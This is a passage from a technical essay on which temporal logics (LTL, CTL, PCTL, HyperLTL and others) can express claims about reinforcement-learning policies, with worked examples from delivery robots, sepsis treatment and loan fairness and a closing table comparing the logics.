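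The theorems also do not provide a formula that people could read. Yang and colleagues translate a transformer into LTL through an intermediate program, and one step can make that program exponentially larger. Transformers that fail to match LTL may still have an explanation in LTL. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real transformers have a fixed maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens, and that with that limit every property has some formula.

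### Quantities, time and objects

Thresholds that designers fix in advance limit what a formula can express about quantities, as in the parking task. Signal temporal logic puts the thresholds inside the formula, so a search can adjust them. But the search must choose among infinitely many numbers, and the result may contain thresholds such as 1.69 that mean little to a reader. Comparing a quantity with its earlier value, as in "the battery is fuller than at the start", still requires an extra signal that records the difference.

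LTL formulas also ignore the time between steps. Two runs with the same sequence of labels satisfy the same formulas even if one takes a minute and the other an hour. Metric temporal logic adds a time to each step and time limits to the operators, as in F≤60 delivered for "delivered within 60 seconds". When steps are evenly spaced, these limits only abbreviate nested X's, but the shorter notation raises the memory needed to decide satisfiability from polynomial to exponential. In continuous time, if formulas can require events to be exactly one minute apart, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable.

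Objects cause a different problem. The formula G(picked → F delivered) looks like "every parcel the robot picks up is delivered", but a robot that picks up ten parcels and delivers only the last one satisfies it. With ten known parcels, designers can use 20 propositions and write G(pickedᵢ → F deliveredᵢ) for each parcel i. If nobody knows in advance how many parcels there will be, they need first-order temporal logic, which has variables for objects:

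∀x G(picked(x) → F delivered(x))

Satisfiability is undecidable for this logic as a whole, but this formula is easy to check on a recorded run because software can go through the parcels one by one. Each parcel needs an identifier in the log, and a checker working during the run has to store the identifier of every parcel still on board.

### Features without a name

More powerful operators do not help if the labels leave out what matters. Two runs with the same sequence of labels satisfy the same LTL and LDLf formulas. Suppose a robot has learned to brake on glossy floor tiles, but its propositions cover only distances, the battery and the dock. No formula can then mention gloss. If the tiles are near the dock, a search may return a formula about braking near the dock, much as *F coin* fitted the CoinRun agent in training. The network may also respond to a combination of texture and lighting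 that has no name.

One way to extend the vocabulary is to learn from images which propositions are true. Andreoni and colleagues do this in their October 2026 work on world models, which predict how an environment will change. Their neural network takes an image of a gridworld and, for each cell, gives each concept a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In one of their two games, the concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door.

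People supply the concept names and the rules of the game in LTLf. For each training episode, they also say whether formulas such as F at_goal are true, but they do not label individual images. Training adjusts the network so that the formulas get the right truth values and the rules hold. It also compares the next state predicted from the rules with the state the network detects in the next image.

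Vacuous truth also caused trouble here. One rule requires that if the agent moves right but stays in the same cell, there is a wall to its right. The network could satisfy this rule by reporting that there is no agent anywhere. Andreoni and colleagues therefore prevent training on such rules from changing the "if" part, and results were poor without this measure.

The network recognised the concepts almost perfectly when "and" meant multiplying degrees of truth. Its accuracy was only slightly lower in the harder game when it trained on 50 episodes. It failed at every training size, up to 3,200 episodes, when "and" meant taking the minimum.

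Named concepts also made the rules easy to change. In one test, a door opened and closed at alternate steps. LTLf can express this rule because *door* is one of the concepts, so the door's current state shows what its next state will be. When Andreoni and colleagues replaced the old rules and kept the trained network, the system solved 94.9% of the test problems. A purely neural world model, which could not be given the new rules, solved 7.2%.

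The network learns to recognize the concepts it is given names for, but it doesn't find new ones. The method also assumes complete rules, no randomness and images that show the whole state. Andreoni and colleagues warn that incomplete rules may lead to shortcuts, in which the learned concepts satisfy the rules but don't match their names.

Other world models learn their own yes-or-no variables, which have no predefined meaning. Researchers have to match them to known concepts after training, usually with probes. A probe needs labelled examples, so it could identify a variable for glossy tiles only if someone had thought to label tiles for gloss.

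## What a formula cannot say about a policy as a whole

Even if the propositions cover everything that matters, including the gloss on the floor tiles, an LTL formula applies to each run separately, which limits what it can express about the policy that produces them.

A formula picks out the set of label sequences that make it true, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that its run produces a sequence in that set. If two policies give every set of label sequences the same probability, they satisfy every formula with the same probability, so no list of formulas and their probabilities can distinguish them.

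Conversely, if the two distributions differ, some sequence of labels is more likely to begin a run of one policy than a run of the other. A formula with enough X operators can describe that sequence step by step, so the two policies satisfy it with different probabilities. Two policies therefore differ in their probability of satisfying some LTL formula exactly when their distributions over labelled runs differ.

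### Differences that leave the runs unchanged

Two policies can produce the same runs and still choose different actions in states that neither visits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states. Both policies stay in the first state forever, but they would take different actions in the second. Similarly, two delivery robots might never go near a stairwell. If someone put them there, one would wait for help and the other would drive down the stairs. An experimenter who can start the robots in the stairwell can record new runs that a formula can distinguish.

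A policy may also be indifferent between actions that lead to the same labels. If two corridors lead to the dock and no proposition distinguishes them, a robot that always goes left has the same labelled runs as one that tosses a coin. Adding a proposition for the left corridor distinguishes the two robots, but it doesn't show why the first one goes left. It might prefer that corridor, or it might break ties by taking the first option on a list. Making the left corridor slightly longer would help distinguish these explanations.

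Finally, the runs don't show how the policy chose its actions. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to choose drug doses for simulated intensive-care patients. It achieved the highest possible survival probability, but relied mainly on the doses it had already given and much less on changes in the patient's condition. Gross warns that such a policy could fail on patients unlike those in the data. No formula about survival would reveal this reliance on past doses, because a policy that relied mainly on the patient's condition could have the same survival probability. The evidence has to come from the network, as it did for the maze and Sokoban agents. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines formulas with evidence from the network by examining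 the network's inner workings in states that satisfy a chosen safety property.

### Preferences and trade-offs

A formula divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it cannot express which of two failures is worse. The formula F delivered ∧ G ¬hazard is false both for a run with no delivery and for a run through a danger zone. Measuring the two parts separately shows how often each failure happens, but not how many missed deliveries the robot, or its operator, would accept to prevent one accident.

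Subramani and colleagues compared LTL with 16 other ways of stating an objective in reinforcement learning. Each formalism ranks the policies in an environment, and LTL ranks them by their probability of satisfying the formula. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. The researchers determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

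One of their examples has a single state and three actions, a, b and c, which all lead back to it. No LTL formula can rank always taking a above always taking b, and always taking b above always taking c. Each of these policies has only one possible run, so it satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1. Ranking the first policy above the second requires the second to have probability 0, but ranking the second above the third requires it to have probability 1. Ordinary rewards can produce this ranking, for instance with 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. If γ = 0.9, the three policies have total discounted rewards of 10, 0 and −10.

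The same argument applies to any three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. It doesn't apply if the policies or the environment are stochastic, because satisfaction probabilities can then take many values. Two formulas together can also rank the three policies. The first policy satisfies both G a and G(a ∨ b), the second satisfies only G(a ∨ b), and the third satisfies neither. Counting satisfied formulas gives the desired ranking, but someone has to decide to count them and how much weight to give each.

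LTL can also express rankings that ordinary rewards cannot. In the earlier example, an agent must stay in its starting state forever. The formula puts the policy that never leaves in first place, and ties every policy with some chance of leaving at each step for last. Discounted rewards can't produce this ranking, because a small change in the chance of leaving changes the expected total only slightly. So if all the policies that might leave had the same total, the policy that never leaves would have that total too.

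This discontinuity is of little use for comparing real agents, nearly all of which have some chance of slipping. Another of the paper's examples is more practical. An agent alternates between two states, starting in either with equal probability, and can take action a or b in each. We want it to take different actions in the two states, but either assignment will do. If the reward depends only on the latest step, preferring "a then b" to "a then a" requires b to have a higher reward than a in the second state, while preferring "b then a" to "b then b" requires a to have the higher reward there. These requirements contradict each other, so no such reward can express the preference, but the formula G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → X a) expresses it directly.

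Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise. They suspect, but did not prove, that no algorithm can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general. At the top of their ordering by expressiveness, a user lists the desired ranking of all policies. Another highly expressive formalism applies an arbitrary function to several expected rewards. Their proof of its full expressive power uses a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 40,000 for an environment with 100 states and four actions. LTL and several more practical formalisms can each express rankings that the others can't. The comparison covers only policies without memory, but the negative results also hold for policies with memory.

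The three-action example shows that two explanations of a trained policy, "takes the ramp" and "prefers the ramp to the lift, and the lift to the stairs", can fit the same runs. To learn the policy's second and third choices, an experimenter has to block the ramp and then the lift.

### What the agent could still do

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls tasks "modal" if they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Its example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, which the agent can follow without ever returning.

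Computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981, can express such instructions. It treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one next state is possible. CTL puts A, for "on all paths", or E, for "on at least one path", before every temporal operator. The formula AG EF home means that from every state on every path, at least one path leads home.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home, as two small systems show:

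- In the open yard, the robot starts outside. At each step it can stay outside or go home, and once home it remains there.
- In the locked yard, the robot starts outside and can only stay there.

AG EF home is true of the open yard and false of the locked one. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF home. Then every run in the open yard would satisfy φ, including the run in which the robot stays outside forever. That is the only run in the locked yard, so the locked yard would also satisfy φ, which is a contradiction because AG EF home is false there. In general, removing some of a system's runs can never make a true LTL formula false, but it can make a true statement about what is possible false.

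The proof assumes that a policy satisfies a formula only if every run does. The result changes if the formula only has to hold with probability one. For example, if the policy in the open yard goes home with probability 0.1 at each step, the probability that it never goes home is zero. For a fixed policy in a finite system, AG EF home is equivalent to "G F home has probability one". If the robot can always reach home with some positive probability, then on an endless run it will keep returning with probability one. If it can enter a state with no way back, it has some chance of ending up there.

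When operators say a robot could get home, they usually mean that it would if it acted differently. A policy that always stays outside produces the same run whether the yard's gate is locked or unlocked, so no formula about its runs can distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, we need to know which actions the environment allows.

Designers could include this information in the labels. If *can_return* is true in exactly those states from which home is reachable, the LTL formula G can_return requires that home always remain reachable. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about rewards. In any given environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way a modal task does, but no single reward function does so in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. They also argue that building the reward is laborious, because someone has to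 list the states from which return is possible, and that this defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown environment. The proposition *can_return* has the same drawback, since a robot that moves to another building needs new labels.

Modal instructions may also be safer. Skalse and Abate compare telling an agent to avoid unsafe states with telling it to avoid any state from which it could soon reach an unsafe one. An agent that follows the second instruction keeps some distance from unsafe states, which helps if the real risk is higher than in its training simulation.

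CTL cannot replace LTL, because it has no equivalent of F G up. The closest attempt, AF AG up, is too strong. For example, suppose a pendulum starts upright and may fall once, at any step, then recovers and stays up for good. Every run satisfies F G up. But on the run in which the pendulum never falls, a fall always remains possible, so AG up is never true. CTL* includes both CTL and LTL, because it lets users apply A and E to whole temporal formulas, as in A(F G up) ∧ AG EF home.

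A formula in CTL doesn't always need CTL's extra power. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states safety properties in CTL, but LTL can also express its two examples, that collisions never happen and that the agent doesn't reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

### Thresholds on probability

LTL has no symbol for "in at least 90% of runs". Probabilistic LTL, the logic that Roy and colleagues used to separate good policies from bad ones, puts a threshold in front of an LTL formula. "The robot reaches its goal in at least 90% of runs" becomes P≥0.9[F goal]. Their introductory example is a robot that fetches coffee, takes it to an office and avoids a decoration:

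P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration]

Each part has its own threshold, so a user who wants both to hold in at least 90% of runs has to put the conjunction inside a single P operator.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) allows only one temporal operator directly inside each probability operator P, but P operators can be nested. The formula P≥1[G P≥0.9[F home]] means that, with probability one, the robot always has at least a 90% chance of getting home from where it is.

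PCTL formulas with nested probability thresholds can distinguish policies that have the same distribution of labelled runs. For example, two robots each go from a hall into a corridor, then reach either the destination or a danger zone with equal probability. The first robot tosses a coin in the corridor to decide where to go. The second tosses it in the hall to choose between two corridors with the same label, one leading only to the destination and the other only to the danger zone. The formula P≥1[X P≥0.5[F delivered]] requires the chance of delivery to be at least half after the first step. The first robot satisfies it, but the second does not, because half the time its first step takes it into a corridor with no chance of delivery. PCTL can make this distinction because it evaluates formulas at states, and the second robot's two corridors are different states. The difference matters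 to an operator who can stop the robot in the corridor.

An exact check of a PCTL formula requires a model with all the transition probabilities. Gross uses COOL-MC, which starts from the initial state, looks up the trained policy's action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to. The result is a Markov chain, often much smaller than the full environment. A model checker then calculates the probability that each formula holds.

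In the first state of a simplified model from the paper, action a0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Action a1 leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. A policy that chooses a0 therefore has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, while one that chooses a1 has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Only the first policy satisfies P≥0.8[F survival].

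The full model comes from about 17,000 patient records and describes each state with 47 clinical features. To find out which features the policy relied on, Gross removed individual inputs and measured how its behaviour changed. COOL-MC can also label each state with the feature that most influences the policy there. PCTL formulas can then describe how the policy chooses actions as well as what happens to the patient. The same-distribution argument no longer applies because the labels now include facts about the network, so policies influenced by different features no longer have the same labelled runs.

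*COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to maintaining a network of bridges and reports a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under the trained policy. This figure is exact for the model, but it is only as accurate as the model's transition probabilities. Such work is still uncommon in explanation research, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that probabilistic model checking could interest the field more.

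Researchers can also use a threshold as a constraint on training. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a policy is feasible if the initial state of its Markov chain satisfies a given PCTL formula. An LTL objective instead ranks a policy that succeeds in 95% of runs above one that succeeds in 90%. Subramani and colleagues show that no method of scoring runs and averaging the scores can rank all policies that meet a threshold equally while ranking them above those that don't. Suppose there are only two possible runs, a good one and a bad one, and we want the good one at least half the time. A policy that always produces the good run must then score the same as one that produces it half the time. This requires both runs to have the same score, so a policy that never produces the good run would score just as well.

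### Comparisons between runs

Some requirements concern pairs of runs. For example, a policy might decide on loans, with each run consisting of an application and then a decision. Equal treatment requires that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as ethnic group, get the same decision. If the policy grants a loan to an applicant with a high income and no debt in one run, and refuses an applicant from another group with the same finances in a second run, neither run is evidence of unfairness without the other.

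No LTL formula that every run must satisfy can express equal treatment. A policy that approves every applicant and one that refuses every applicant both treat applicants equally, so the formula would have to be true of every approval and every refusal. It would then also be true of every run of a policy that approves one group and refuses the other.

Clarkson and Schneider gave such requirements the name "hyperproperties". An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the set of all its runs is one of the members. The logic HyperLTL expresses many hyperproperties by adding variables for runs. Each proposition carries the name of a run, so approve_τ is true when *approve* holds at the current step of run τ, and the temporal operators move along all the runs together. Hsu,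 Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HypRL*, give its grammar:

φ ::= ∃τ φ | ∀τ φ | ψ

ψ ::= p_τ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

If the finances consist of the propositions *income* and *debt*, equal treatment is

∀τ ∀τ′ (((income_τ ↔ income_τ′) ∧ (debt_τ ↔ debt_τ′)) → X(approve_τ ↔ approve_τ′))

The formula doesn't mention the protected attribute, so it applies to any two applicants with the same finances, whether or not they are from the same group. A policy that approves 70% of applicants at random in every group violates it, because some applicants with the same finances get different decisions. A requirement that groups have equal approval rates needs a logic that compares probabilities, such as HyperPCTL.

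In this small example, a list of probability statements could replace the HyperLTL formula. Income and debt have only four combinations, and for each one either approval or refusal must have probability zero. If applicants supplied two such facts at each of ten steps, there would be 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations, but a HyperLTL formula could still be short.

Stability under small changes to the input is another hyperproperty. If x is a measurement, a first attempt is

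∀τ ∀τ′ (|x_τ − x_τ′| < 0.01 → (brake_τ ↔ brake_τ′))

Requiring the same decision whenever two values of x are close is too strong if x can take any value in a range. A chain of small steps connects any two values, and the decision must stay the same at each step, so the car would have to either always brake or never brake. A workable version applies only near chosen inputs, or requires numerical actions such as braking force to be close instead of identical.

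### Training on hyperproperties

Hsu and colleagues train policies to satisfy HyperLTL formulas. In one of their examples, a firefighter must reach three burning cells in a grid, and a medic must reach two victims. The two must stay close together, and the medic must not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has been there. For a burning cell f, this last rule is (¬f_τ′) U f_τ, where τ is the firefighter's path and τ′ is the medic's. The formula begins with ∀τ ∃τ′, so there must be a suitable medic's path for every path of the firefighter.

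Their method first replaces "there is a path τ′" with a function that produces the medic's path from the firefighter's. It then calculates the robustness of the combined paths, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses as its reward. On a 3 × 3 grid, the medic's task took 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for agents trained on a hand-written reward. The firefighter took 19 steps instead of 33, although four are enough.

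In another test, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with CQ-learning, a multi-agent algorithm, run both with and without a shield that blocks unsafe actions. Each cell of the table gives the average number of steps, then the average number of collisions.

| Map | CQ-learning | With shield | With HyperLTL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0; 0.19 | 17.4; 0 | 7.6; 0.25 |
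| Pentagon | 36.5; 0.28 | 75.2; 0 | 11.9; 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0; 0.01 | 11.5; 0 | 12.5; 0 |
| MIT | 41.3; 0.20 | 33.5; 0 | 23.2; 0 |

The HyperLTL reward made the agents much faster on three maps, but on two maps they still collided, which the formula forbids. They may have collided more often than agents trained without the formula, though the standard errors are too large to be sure. A shield is the better choice if collisions are unacceptable.

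These experiments provide little evidence about requirements such as equal treatment. The firefighter and the medic act at the same time in the same grid, so a designer could record both in one run and write the rule about cell f in ordinary LTL. None of the tasks tests whether a single policy treats two similar situations alike.

### Choosing a logic

The table lists the simplest suitable logic for each kind of claim. Unless otherwise noted, the computational requirements are for checking a known, finite model of the policy and its environment.

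| Claim about the policy | Can LTL express it? | Simplest logic that can | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run delivers and avoids danger | yes | LTL | time grows in proportion to the model, but can grow exponentially with the formula |
| At least 90% of runs reach the goal | only with a threshold added | PCTL or probabilistic LTL | needs transition probabilities; time is polynomial in the size of the model |
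| At least 90% of runs dock and then deliver | only with a threshold added | probabilistic LTL | as above, but time can grow exponentially with the formula |
| The robot always has at least a 90% chance of getting home | no | PCTL | needs transition probabilities and the states behind the labels |
| The robot could always return home | no | CTL | needs a model of all available actions; time grows with model size times formula length |
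| The robot could always return home, and in every run it eventually stays upright for good | no | CTL* | about the same as for LTL |
| Applicants with the same finances get the same decision | no | HyperLTL with two "for all" quantifiers | has to consider pairs of states, so time grows with the square of the model |
| Every path of one agent has a suitable path for another | no | HyperLTL with "for all" and "there is" | each switch between the two quantifiers can add an exponential |
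| The robot prefers the ramp to the lift and the lift to the stairs | no, if each choice gives a single certain run | none of these; a reward function or a ranked list of formulas | someone has to choose the rewards or the ranking |
| The robot would wait for help in a stairwell it never visits | not from its usual runs | LTL, on runs that start in the stairwell | someone has to start the robot there |
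| The policy relies on past doses more than on the patient's condition | only with labels that describe the network | LTL or PCTL with such labels | someone has to measure what influences the network in each state |
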